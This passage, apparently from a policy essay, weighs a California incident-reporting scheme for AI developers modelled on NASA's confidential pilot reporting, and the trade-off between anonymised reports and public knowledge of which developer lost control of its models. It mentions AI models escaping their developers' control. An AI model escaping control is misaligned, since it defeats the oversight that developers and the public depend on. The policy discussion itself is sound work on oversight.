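In American aviation, by contrast, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar scheme might persuade AI developers to report escapes that hurt nobody. But NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If California did the same, researchers and officials could learn from the incidents, but customers and job applicants wouldn't know which developer had lost control of its models.
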